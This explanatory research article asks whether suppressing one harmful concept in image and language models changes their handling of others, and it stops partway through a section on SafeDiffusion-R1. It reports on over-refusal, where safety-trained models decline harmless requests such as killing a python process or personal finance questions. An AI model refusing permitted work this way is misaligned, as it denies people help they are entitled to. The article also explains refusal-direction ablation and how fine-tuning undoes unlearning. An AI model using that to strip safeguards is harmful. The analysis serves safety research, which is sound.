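# Does suppressing one harmful concept in an AI model change how it handles others?

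## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Generative AI models learn from large collections of text and images, and some of what they learn to produce is harmful. Developers respond by training or editing the finished model to suppress particular harms, such as sexual images, hate speech or instructions for making weapons. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion using harmful prompts that were all about nudity. Afterwards, an automatic detector also flagged fewer of the images the model generated from prompts about violence and hate. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern after erasing only "nudity" from the same model.

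One possible reason is that the model represents different harms in a partly shared form, so suppressing one changes the others. There are other possible reasons, and we need a few terms to tell them apart. The target category is the harm that the training or edit aims to suppress, and every other harm is off-target. Spillover is a change that the intervention on the target causes in an off-target category. A lower score for violence, for example, is not enough to show spillover, because the score can fall for reasons that have little to do with violence.

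### Embeddings and directions

A neural network works on lists of numbers, called vectors. An embedding is a vector that represents a text, an image or an intermediate state of the model's computation. Researchers usually call the intermediate states activations. A vector may hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, and it is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Training gives such a space its meaning, as in CLIP, a model on which many image generators and image detectors build. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained them together on more than 400 million pairs of images and texts to predict which text belonged to which image (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, 2022). The vector for a photograph of a dog is therefore near the vector for the sentence "a photo of a dog". The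 usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b, or (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (1, 0) and (1, 1) it is about 0.71.

A direction is a line in this space along which some property, such as harmfulness, varies. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average embedding of one group of examples from that of another. Kumar and colleagues used five short descriptions of acceptable pictures, among them "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three phrases describing nudity and explicit content. They subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one and scaled the result to length 1. A prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and this "safety direction", and a negative score marks the prompt as unsafe. A direction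 built this way reflects every average difference between the two groups. Because one group described nudity and the other described wholesomeness in general, the direction may measure more than nudity.

Models can also store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. Even unrelated features must then overlap a little.

### How a prompt reaches the picture

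Stable Diffusion has three parts: a text encoder, a large network called the U-Net, and a decoder. The text encoder, which comes from CLIP in the early versions, turns the prompt into embeddings. The U-Net starts from random noise and, at each of about fifty steps, predicts the remaining noise and subtracts part of it. The decoder expands the result into a full picture.

The prompt conditions this process through the U-Net's cross-attention layers, which take in the prompt's embeddings at every step. The other layers matter as well: Gandikota and colleagues found that they contribute the features of a car even when the word "car" is missing from the prompt. To strengthen the prompt's influence, the model makes two predictions at each step, ε(x, c) with the prompt c and ε(x) without it, and exaggerates the difference between them:

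ε(x) + α[ε(x, c) − ε(x)], with α greater than 1.

The term in brackets is what the prompt adds to the picture.

### What each kind of intervention changes

Concept erasure means changing a model so that it no longer produces or represents a chosen concept. Gandikota and colleagues trained a copy of the model until its prediction for the prompt "nudity" matched ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)], where c is "nudity" and η sets the strength. Reversing the sign of the bracket moves the copy away from whatever the word used to add, and the method needs no new images. To erase an artist's style, they retrained only the cross-attention layers, so that the edit affected images mainly when a prompt named the artist. For nudity they retrained the remaining layers, because many prompts lead to nude images without mentioning nudity. An edit to those layers affects every image, whatever the prompt, so it is more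 likely to affect other content.

Some methods don't change the weights (the numbers learned in training). In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) applied a similar subtraction while the model generated each image, and removed a list of harms at once.

The most common intervention in language models is refusal training, which uses further training on examples or preferences to teach the model to decline certain requests. The model may still be able to write what it declines to write. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that raises or lowers its tendency to refuse. They found each model's direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful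 ones.

Researchers can then change the activations while the model runs. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) use the two standard operations, steering and ablation, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Steering adds a multiple of a direction r to an activation x, which gives x + αr. Ablation removes the part of x that lies along r, which gives x − (x · r)r when r has length 1. For example, if x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4) and leaves the part of x perpendicular to r unchanged.

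Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest. RMU, one of the methods that *ConceptGuard* (2026) surveys, disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text. How much this removes is open to dispute, because later fine-tuning can largely undo the effect. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a more drastic version, in which the model forgets everything outside a domain that the developer chooses to keep. This brought the success rate of harmful requests close to zero, compared with roughly 5 to 10% for refusal training, but the model also lost harmless abilities outside the domain.

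### The prompts and detectors behind the scores

Much of the evidence on image models rests on one set of prompts, I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), which Schramowski and colleagues published with Safe Latent Diffusion. It contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion. The team searched Lexica, an online gallery of generated images, for 26 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they kept the prompts of up to 250 top results.

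Lexica ranked its images by CLIP similarity to the keyword. A prompt can therefore be labeled "violence" without containing a violent word, and a separate text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic. A prompt can also belong to several categories, because some images matched more than one keyword. The choice of keywords makes the boundaries between categories less clear, since "humiliation" counts as violence, "bullying" as harassment, and "obscene gestures" as shocking.

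A detector labels an output as harmful or as a refusal. It can be a classifier, a second model acting as judge, or a rule that looks for certain words. Two detectors do most of the labelling on I2P. One is Q16, named after the question of whether data might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety, which appears in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built Q16 on CLIP. They kept both encoders fixed and adjusted two text embeddings, one for inappropriate images and one for acceptable ones, to fit human ratings. For those ratings, 2,716 people had placed nearly 3,000 pictures on a scale from immoral to moral. Q16 gives a new image the label of whichever embedding is closer.

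Q16 returns the same label for every harm, so a model's "violence" rate on I2P is the share of images from violence prompts that Q16 labeled inappropriate for any reason.

NudeNet is narrower and detects exposed body parts. Q16 does poorly on explicit nudity because its training pictures contained little of it. Schramowski and colleagues therefore ran both detectors and counted an image as inappropriate if either one flagged it, though they accepted only exposed genitalia from NudeNet. Kumar and colleagues scored the seven categories with Q16 alone and used NudeNet to count many kinds of body parts, including feet and armpits. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same detectors and the same rules for combining them.

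### Three outcomes that share a name

An intervention on one harm may also reduce harmful outputs in another category. Taken alone, this is good for safety, but the effect is unintended, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it without testing it separately.

Suppressing one concept may instead lead to fewer refusals in another category, a loss of safety that a developer will miss by checking only the target category. Refusals and harmful outputs are also less closely linked than they seem. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero a tiny set of weights that support harmful answers. Harmful answers then dropped sharply, even in models where the team had also disabled the ability to refuse. Those models often produced incoherent text instead, so a count of refusals would have overstated how dangerous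 they were.

The remaining outcome is the loss of harmless knowledge or ability. When Gandikota and colleagues erased one of ten object classes, such as the French horn or the golf ball, a classifier recognised the other nine in 63.2% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%. Some losses are narrower. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that erasing "red car" also affected pictures of red buses, a kind of side effect that existing measures of erasure miss. Such losses make a model less useful but not more dangerous. They can be mistaken for an improvement in safety, because a model that draws people badly will also draw fewer recognisable injuries.

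Refusal is also easy to mistake for lost knowledge. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks, but they refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. A test that scores only the answers would count those refusals as lost knowledge.

### Two meanings of "distant"

The result for nudity-trained models is surprising because violence seems distant from nudity. But "distant" can mean either that two harms share little subject matter to a human reader, or that a model's embeddings, activations or weights for them have little in common.

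Malware and hate speech are distant in the human sense, but Orgad and colleagues found that removing weights selected on malware requests alone substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. They excluded prompts that fell under both the category they pruned and the one they tested, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. The harms were close in terms of weight overlap. The weights selected for malware overlapped substantially with those selected for physical harm, while weights selected for a harmful category hardly overlapped with those selected for trivia questions.

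Concepts that are close in meaning can also be far apart in a model's activations. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a concept's region in an image model's activations lies close to the regions of its neighbours. The share was 0.89 for "dog", whose neighbours include "puppy". It was only 0.27 for "castle", although "fortress", "palace" and "citadel" are very close to it in meaning.

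A model also has no single measure of the distance between concepts, so a claim that two harms are far apart should name the space in which someone measured the distance. Wang and colleagues found that nine of ten concepts overlapped with others in the CLIP text embeddings of SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. They measured no overlap for any of five concepts in the different text encoder of another image model, FLUX, but erasing a concept from FLUX still damaged its neighbours. The overlap can evidently arise later, in the network that forms the image. Similarly, in a plot of embedded harmful texts in *HarmProfile* (2026), hate, privacy violations and sexual content form tight, separate clusters, while fraud and illicit activity partly overlap. This is compatible with the shared weights that Orgad and colleagues found, because the plot compares what finished texts are about, while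 the weights concern how a model produces them.

### The rival explanations

Five explanations are available for the nudity result and others like it, and several may be true at once.

- Shared representation: the model encodes different harms along partly shared directions or in partly shared weights, so that an intervention on one carries over to the rest.
- A common refusal switch: a language model may keep the harms separate and still route them all to one mechanism for refusing, which would fit the finding of Joad and colleagues that steering along any of eleven distinct refusal directions raised refusals in nearly the same way.
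- General damage: the intervention has cost the model quality or ability that is not specific to any harm, and harmful outputs have become rarer along with good ones.
- Overlap between test categories: the categories share prompts or content, as when self-harm appears within a violent scene, a case that *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) mentions, so that removing one harm directly removes part of another.
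- Detector artifact: the detector's score has changed without a matching change in the property it is meant to measure, a real danger with tools like the word-matching rule in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which caught only 57.5% of refusals.

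## How suppression could spread through shared directions

A small worked case shows what it would mean for two harms to share part of their representation. Suppose a model's space has three perpendicular axes of length 1: s for content that is unsafe in general, n for nudity and v for violence. Each harm has a general part and a part of its own:

nudity = 0.6s + 0.8n

violence = 0.6s + 0.8v

Both vectors have length 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Their cosine similarity therefore equals their dot product, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and all of it comes from the s axis.

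### Removing one harm's direction from another

Ablation gives x' = x − (x · r)r. Let r be nudity and x be violence. Then x · r is 0.36, and

x' = 0.6s + 0.8v − 0.36(0.6s + 0.8n) = 0.384s − 0.288n + 0.8v.

The general unsafe part has fallen 36%, from 0.6 to 0.384, while the violence part is still 0.8. Spillover would therefore show up on a detector that responds to s but not on one that responds to v. Both results would be correct, because the detectors measure different things.

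The loss of 36% equals the cosine of 0.36 only because the general part is the same size in both harms. If its size is a in the removed concept and b in the other, ablation leaves b(1 − a²) in the other concept. The fraction lost is a², so it depends only on the concept the developer removes. If nudity were 0.8s + 0.6n instead, violence would lose 64% of its general part when nudity was removed, but nudity would still lose only 36% when violence was removed. Spillover can therefore be stronger one way than the other, even though the cosine is the same both ways.

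Detectors built on CLIP compare the angles between vectors and ignore their lengths. In the calculation, ablation shortened the violence vector to a length of 0.93. Scaled back to length 1, the vector has a general part of 0.41 and a violence part of 0.86, up from 0.8. An angle-based detector's violence score could therefore rise slightly.

Ablation can also weaken harmless content. Suppose a nude sculpture is 0.8n + 0.6a, where a is another perpendicular axis for art. Its cosine with the removed nudity direction is 0.64, and ablation cuts its nudity part from 0.8 to 0.288. The sculpture loses more than violence does because it is closer to the removed direction. Ablation would not change a landscape with no part along s or n. Steering is less selective, because subtracting 0.36r from every activation would push even the landscape away from nudity and general unsafety, although it contained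 neither.

How far suppression spreads also depends heavily on how researchers find r. The usual method is to subtract averages, which *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) calls difference-in-means. This gives different directions for different comparison prompts. If the harmful prompts are all about nudity and are compared with neutral, harmless ones, r includes s. If they are compared with violent prompts instead, s cancels out and r becomes (n − v)/√2. Ablating that direction turns violence into 0.6s + 0.4n + 0.4v, which keeps all of the general part and loses half of the violence part.

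### Perpendicular directions can still interact

The algebra above describes a single layer, where ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other unchanged. But later layers transform the result nonlinearly, so the other direction may still be affected there. Wollschläger and colleagues tested this by searching for a direction that controls refusal and is perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Ablating either one on 128 harmful instructions weakened the other in later layers. Suppressing one harm could therefore affect another even if their directions are perpendicular.

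Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are tools that break a model's activations into many learned components, each with a direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that "shared" could mean for these components. Two components can have similar directions, be active on the same inputs, or have similar effects on the model's output. The paper proves that components can have identical directions and never be active together, or perpendicular directions and always be active together.

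Two perpendicular directions can have the same effect on the output. For example, if a later layer adds two coordinates, a step along either (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises the output by the same amount. When the output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity of two components' effects is the product of how much they are active together and the cosine between their directions after the model has mapped them to the output. Two components that are never active together therefore score zero. But if they lie along the same direction, ablating it removes both, so a score of zero does not rule out spillover.

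### How training on one example changes another

Most developers train the model rather than projecting a direction out of its activations. The effect of training on other inputs depends on gradients. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the output f(x) would change for a slight increase in each weight. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, start from a training step that changes the output on x by a small amount ε. The required change in the weights is

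δθ = ε ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The same change in the weights alters the output on another input x' by approximately

ε [∇f(x') · ∇f(x)] / ‖∇f(x)‖².

Training on x changes the output on x' in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. The two outputs move in the same direction if the inner product is positive and in opposite directions if it is negative. If it is zero, the output on x' doesn't change.

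In the simplest model, the output is w · x, a weighted sum of the activations x, and its gradient with respect to the weights w is x. The overlap between two gradients is therefore the same as the overlap between the two activation vectors. With the overlap of 0.36 from before, a gradient step that lowers the nudity vector's score by 0.1 also lowers the violence vector's score by 0.036.

Deeper networks break the match. For a weight that carries an activation into a neuron, the gradient is the activation multiplied by that neuron's effect on the output. Charpiat and colleagues show that, in a network where each weight is used only once, the inner product becomes

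∇f(x) · ∇f(x') = Σ λᵢ aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x').

Here aᵢ is an activation, and λᵢ is the sum, over the neurons that use aᵢ, of each neuron's effect on f(x) times its effect on f(x'). Suppose a nudity prompt and a violence prompt both give an activation of 1, which feeds two neurons. Only the first neuron affects the output for the nudity prompt, and only the second does for the violence prompt. Then λᵢ is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, and suppression does not spread through this activation. If the activation instead fed a single neuron that raised one output and lowered the other, λᵢ would be negative, and training that suppressed one harm could strengthen the other.

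Lowering one output by a given amount can affect a second output more than lowering the second by the same amount affects the first. The inner product of their gradients is the same in both cases, but the formula divides it by the squared length of the trained example's gradient. Suppose the nudity gradient has length 2, the violence gradient has length 1 and their cosine is 0.36, so their inner product is 0.72. Lowering the nudity output by 0.1 lowers the violence output by 0.018, while lowering the violence output by 0.1 lowers the nudity output by 0.072.

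Language models have an output for every token in their vocabulary, so the single inner product becomes a matrix of inner products, usually written K. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used this matrix to study why safety training makes models refuse harmless requests such as "How to kill a python process". They fine-tuned three language models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 toxic prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models refused more than 90% of toxic prompts and the smallest more than 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. K between toxic and toxic-looking prompts remained high throughout training.

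The same team derived an upper bound that connects the two kinds of overlap. If the later layers are frozen, K is at most a constant times h'ᵀQh, plus a small remainder, where h and h' are the activations on the two prompts and Q is a matrix that weights some directions more than others. Low activation overlap along the heavily weighted directions therefore guarantees low gradient overlap, though high activation overlap need not mean high gradient overlap. Lu and colleagues then added a preliminary training stage that pushed the activations of toxic and toxic-looking prompts apart. Ordinary safety training afterwards produced fewer needless refusals, as the gradient argument predicts. XSTest, one of their five tests of needless refusal, also supplied the toxic-looking prompts for the preliminary stage, so the other four tests are better evidence.

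A training step's effect depends on both K and an error signal, which measures how far the model's current output is from the training target. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes K as fairly stable during training, while the error signal changes. Once the model confidently refuses a training prompt, the error signal is small, so further training on that prompt should have little effect on how it handles other prompts, even if K is large.

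This argument relies on a first-order approximation, so it holds for small training steps but is less reliable for long training runs. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found across 14 language tasks that fine-tuning often behaves as the approximation predicts, provided that a prompt turns the task into filling in a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that earlier work mostly assumed the approximation was close without measuring it. The argument is most reliable for light fine-tuning that leaves the model near its starting point.

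Researchers can also test the role of shared components by intervening on them. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), researchers froze the components that two language tasks shared and trained the rest of the model on the first task. Performance on the second task was 2.05% to 84.34% better than after ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the idea that shared components carry the interference, provided that freezing the same number of randomly chosen components helps less. However, the amount of overlap was a poor guide to the size of the effect across models. Training on Yelp reviews improved performance on SST-2, another sentiment task, by 47% in GPT-2, where the overlap was 45.25%, and by 94.5% in Llama-2-7B, where the overlap was 16.75%.

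### Superposition and overlap without related meaning

So far the overlap has come from something that the harms have in common, but superposition makes even unrelated concepts overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in very small networks that had to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The network computes

h = Wx and x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

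where x holds the features, h is the compressed version and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature.

With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

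Storing extra features causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, the others that overlap with it seem slightly active too. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, because overlapping features are then rarely active together and ReLU removes negative interference. Larger spaces also have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

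In the pentagon, each feature has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the two features across from it. Ablating one feature's direction would leave each neighbour with about 90% of its strength along its own direction, but the two features across from it would keep only 35%. When two features point in exactly opposite directions, ablating one removes the other completely. Steering by subtracting a feature's direction would instead strengthen any feature that points the other way, so suppressing nudity could activate something unrelated.

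Whether two features overlap in this way depends on how often they occur together, and similarity in meaning predicts it poorly. Elhage and colleagues found that the networks tended to give perpendicular directions to features that often appeared together and overlapping directions to features that never did. If there was too little room, the networks placed features that appeared together side by side or merged them into a single direction. Merging is one way a general axis like s could arise. Otherwise, superposition gives no reason to expect suppressing nudity to affect violence more than, say, tax forms.

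Random directions also overlap little in a space with many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's internal vectors, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. Ablating one would weaken the other by roughly 0.1%. Superposition could explain a large drop in violence only if the overlap were much greater than chance or the edit removed many directions at once.

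The evidence from real models is also less direct. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still calls superposition a hypothesis in large language models. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, discussed in a later section. They found that making a model forget one entity can damage its knowledge of a seemingly unrelated entity whose representation overlaps with the first.

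### Why raw cosine similarity overstates overlap

In many models, embeddings are anisotropic, meaning that they do not spread evenly in all directions. They crowd into a narrow cone, so almost any two have a high cosine. In these models, a high cosine between the embeddings of two harms is therefore weak evidence that they share a direction.

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 5,000 embeddings that CLIP's text encoder produced from captions of everyday photographs. The average cosine between two embeddings was 0.51, and even the least similar pair had a positive cosine, 0.01. A cosine of 0.5 between "nudity" and "violence" would therefore be unremarkable. Training alone does not explain this similarity, since embeddings from an image network with random weights had an average cosine of 0.99. Liang and colleagues also proved that a random layer followed by ReLU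 usually increases the cosine between two vectors, unless they already point in nearly the same direction.

The average can be higher in language models. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured an average of 0.997 in GPT-2. The average also depends on the input's format. *Fusion Embedding* (2026) reports 0.946 when a language model embedded bare captions, and 0.61 to 0.64 when the captions were in the model's native format.

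*The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) traces the cone in CLIP to clouds of embeddings whose centres lie away from the origin. In the worked example, suppose every embedding also contains 2m, where m is a further perpendicular axis unrelated to harm. The cosine between nudity and violence rises from 0.36 to (4 + 0.36)/(4 + 1), or 0.87. Two concepts with no overlap apart from m would have a cosine of 0.8.

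One remedy is to subtract the average cosine of random pairs, as *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) did. In the example this leaves only 0.07, which gives the right order but understates the overlap. Centring, which subtracts the average embedding from every vector before taking cosines, removes 2m and restores 0.36. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), centring alone brought the average cosine among CLIP's image embeddings, and among its text embeddings, from about 0.3 to zero.

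Centring does not help if the vectors vary much more along some directions than along others. Suppose that, after centring, one axis records the style of a text and typically has values around 10, while another records its topic and has values around 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite topics but a cosine of 0.98. Whitening corrects for this as well. It transforms each vector x into

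z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ),

where μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary along each direction and how those variations go together. The formula centres the vectors, finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary independently, and divides each by its standard deviation. In the example the vectors become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

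Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, whiten CLIP embeddings so that directions with large but irrelevant variation do not dominate comparisons. Ono and colleagues applied this correction to ten standard bias tests in seven models. The tests use cosines to measure, for example, whether some groups of names are closer than others to pleasant words. More than 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance, and some measured associations increased while others decreased. Raw cosines usually make overlap look too large, but they can also hide real differences.

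Whitening can itself mislead research on harm, because it shrinks whatever varies most in the reference data. If half of the reference prompts are harmful, general unsafety may be a direction of large variation. Suppose its standard deviation is twice that of n and v. Whitening then halves the s part of each harm, and the cosine between nudity and violence falls from 0.36 to 0.12, even though the model hasn't changed. Ono and colleagues estimated the average and covariance from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, while Li and colleagues used the same entities they were comparing. Broad, ordinary reference data is safer for measuring overlap between harms.

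An intervention still acts on the raw vectors, so the cone can cause damage as well as misleading measurements. If a developer used the uncentred embedding of nudity as r, most of r would be the common part m. Ablating r would then shrink the common part from 2 to 0.4 in every embedding that overlaps with r only through m, including those of harmless pictures. A difference-in-means direction avoids this because the common part cancels in the subtraction.

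### What each explanation predicts

Four comparisons can help separate the rival explanations, though none settles the matter alone. One is between concepts near the target and concepts further away, to see whether the effect weakens with distance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *SELECT* when they erased ten concepts from an image model: close neighbours of the target were damaged much more than random unrelated concepts. Their method trains the model to treat the target as a replacement concept, and using an unrelated replacement increased the damage both near the target and further away. A study of distance should therefore keep the replacement fixed, or researchers may mistake its effect for overlap with the target.

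Harmless content is a useful control if it includes examples both close to the suppressed concept and far from it. If suppressing nudity damages images of nude sculptures, that is compatible with a shared direction, whereas equal damage to landscapes and bicycles suggests a general loss of quality. To test whether the effect is symmetric, researchers would suppress violence and measure nudity, as well as the reverse. The two effects need not be exactly equal, because both the projection and the gradient calculations allow effects of different sizes.

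Changing the detector needs the most care. In the worked example, switching from a detector of general unsafety to a detector of violence makes a real change disappear. A detector artifact would disappear too, so the switch can't distinguish between them. A fairer check uses human raters or a second detector trained on different data to measure the same property. The table is based on a check of this kind. It lists superposition separately from a common harm direction because their predictions differ.

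| Explanation | Does the effect weaken with distance from the target? | Does it reach harmless content? | Is it symmetric? | Does it survive a change of detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared representation: a common harm direction | Yes, as overlap in activations or gradients falls | Mainly content close to the target | In kind, but the sizes can differ | Yes, if both detectors measure general unsafety |
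| Shared representation: superposition | Yes in the model's space, but not reliably in meaning | Yes, as readily as harmful content | Overlap is mutual, but the sizes can differ | Yes |
| A common refusal switch | Little, among requests that the model treats as harmful | Yes, especially requests that look harmful | Largely, because either intervention changes the same switch | Yes for refusals, but not necessarily for harmful ability |
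| General damage | Little | Yes, widely | Not necessarily; it depends on how damaging each edit is | Often, but measures of quality fall too |
| Overlap between test categories | It follows the amount of shared content and disappears without it | Only where harmless examples contain the target | Not necessarily; one category may contain more of the other | Yes, unless the new detector ignores the target |
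| Detector artifact | It follows the detector's own errors | Possibly, as false changes in score | No reason to expect it | No |

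## Image models trained to remove nudity

Image models provide the longest record for checking these predictions. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues used their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), to erase "nudity" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then generated a picture for every I2P prompt. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 35% to 16% for sexual prompts, as intended. It also fell from 34% to 16% for harassment, 40% to 25% for hate and 43% to 37% for violence, although "nudity" was the only prompt used in training.

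They also trained a copy, at the same strength, to erase a list of 20 harms that included hate, violence, blood and weapons. Averaged over the six non-sexual categories, the rate fell by 52% with the full list and by 26% with the word "nudity" alone. For harassment, erasing "nudity" alone lowered the rate as much as the full list did, but for violence it achieved only a third of the full list's reduction.

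Some of this may come from overlap between the test categories. If a picture from a violence prompt contained a nude body, NudeNet could flag it, so erasing nudity would lower the violence rate even if the violence remained.

### Stronger erasure does more damage elsewhere

Varying ESD's strength setting, η, gives a rough test for general damage to the model. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths, generated 1,000 pictures of each of ten harmless things, such as golf balls and churches, with each edited model, and measured how well a classifier recognised them. The table compares the drop in recognition with the changes on I2P. Its middle column is an unweighted average of the published category rates.

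| Strength η | Fall in images with exposed body parts | Fall in the inappropriate rate, six non-sexual categories | Fall in recognition of harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 40% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 53% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removed only a little more nudity, but it doubled the fall in the other categories and made the loss of recognisable objects almost five times as large. Much of the extra fall at high strength is therefore probably due to general damage to the model.

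That explanation is weaker at η = 1. At that setting, the model's FID on ordinary captions improved slightly, from 14.50 to 13.68. FID measures how far generated pictures are from real photographs, so lower is better. Harmful categories also fell by far more than harmless objects did, as a shared harm direction would predict.

However, golf balls and churches are a poor control for I2P. Many of its harmful pictures presumably show people, since it is hard to depict harassment or self-harm without them. An edit that made the model worse at drawing bodies and faces in general would lower the I2P rates without affecting pictures of golf balls. Harmless pictures of clothed people would be a better control.

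The choice of layers mattered as much as the strength. At η = 3, retraining only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) lowered the average non-sexual rate by 12%, while retraining the remaining layers (ESD-u) lowered it by 40%. ESD-x also removed less sexual content, so the comparison does not isolate spillover, but it fits the earlier expectation that edits outside the cross-attention layers spread further.

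### A reward for wholesome pictures

The drops in *SafeDiffusion-R1* are much larger. Kumar and colleagues trained the same version of Stable Diffusion with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt the model generates 16 pictures, and a reward r scores each one. The method then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

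A = (r − r̄) / σ.

Training makes pictures with a positive A more likely and pictures with a negative A less likely.

The reward compares the embedding i of the picture with the embedding t of the prompt. Both come from HPSv2, a CLIP-style model that its developers tuned to human preferences. If the prompt scores as safe, the reward is simply i · t, which favours pictures that match the prompt. If it scores as unsafe, the reward first moves the prompt towards the safety direction v:

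r = i · (t + αv) / ‖t + αv‖, with α = 0.5.

The model itself still receives the original prompt. The denominator is the same for all 16 pictures, so it cancels when GRPO compares them. The ranking depends only on

i · t + 0.5 (i · v).

A picture can therefore score well by matching the unsafe prompt or by looking safe. Suppose one picture follows a nudity prompt closely, with i · t = 0.30 and i · v = −0.10. Another shows the same scene with the people clothed, with i · t = 0.27 and i · v = 0.02. Their totals are 0.25 and 0.28, so training favours the clothed version.

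For the main run, Kumar and colleagues used about 1,900 nudity prompts written by the chatbot Grok and more than 7,100 harmless prompts that asked for particular objects, numbers, colours and positions. They trained only small adapters in the attention layers, and these had fewer than 0.3% as many weights as the model. The table gives the percentage of I2P pictures that Q16 flagged. It includes a variant with different anchors (the phrases that define v) and two older methods from the same comparison, ESD-u and Forget-Me-Not (FMN).

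| Category | Original model | SafeDiffusion-R1 | Unsafe anchors only | ESD-u | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.0 | 30.7 | 26.8 | 37.7 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.1 | 39.6 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.9 | 36.8 | 33.7 | 46.8 |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.6 | 26.2 | 40.1 | 58.1 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.0 | 40.4 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
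| Overall | 48.9 | 18.1 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 47.8 |

SafeDiffusion-R1 lowered the rate of sexual content by 81% and of shocking content by 75%. Hate, violence and self-harm each fell by about two thirds, and harassment and illegal activity by about one third. Kumar and colleagues call this strong generalisation to harms outside the training domain. It is generalisation in the sense that their harmful training prompts were all about nudity, but the reward was not specific to nudity.

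### What the anchors contributed

Two of the five safe anchors name harms other than nudity: "a non-violent, non-sexual image" and "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons". The other three are generic: "a safe", "a wholesome, PG-rated photo" and "appropriate image". A picture could therefore get a higher reward on a nudity prompt by looking less violent or more wholesome.

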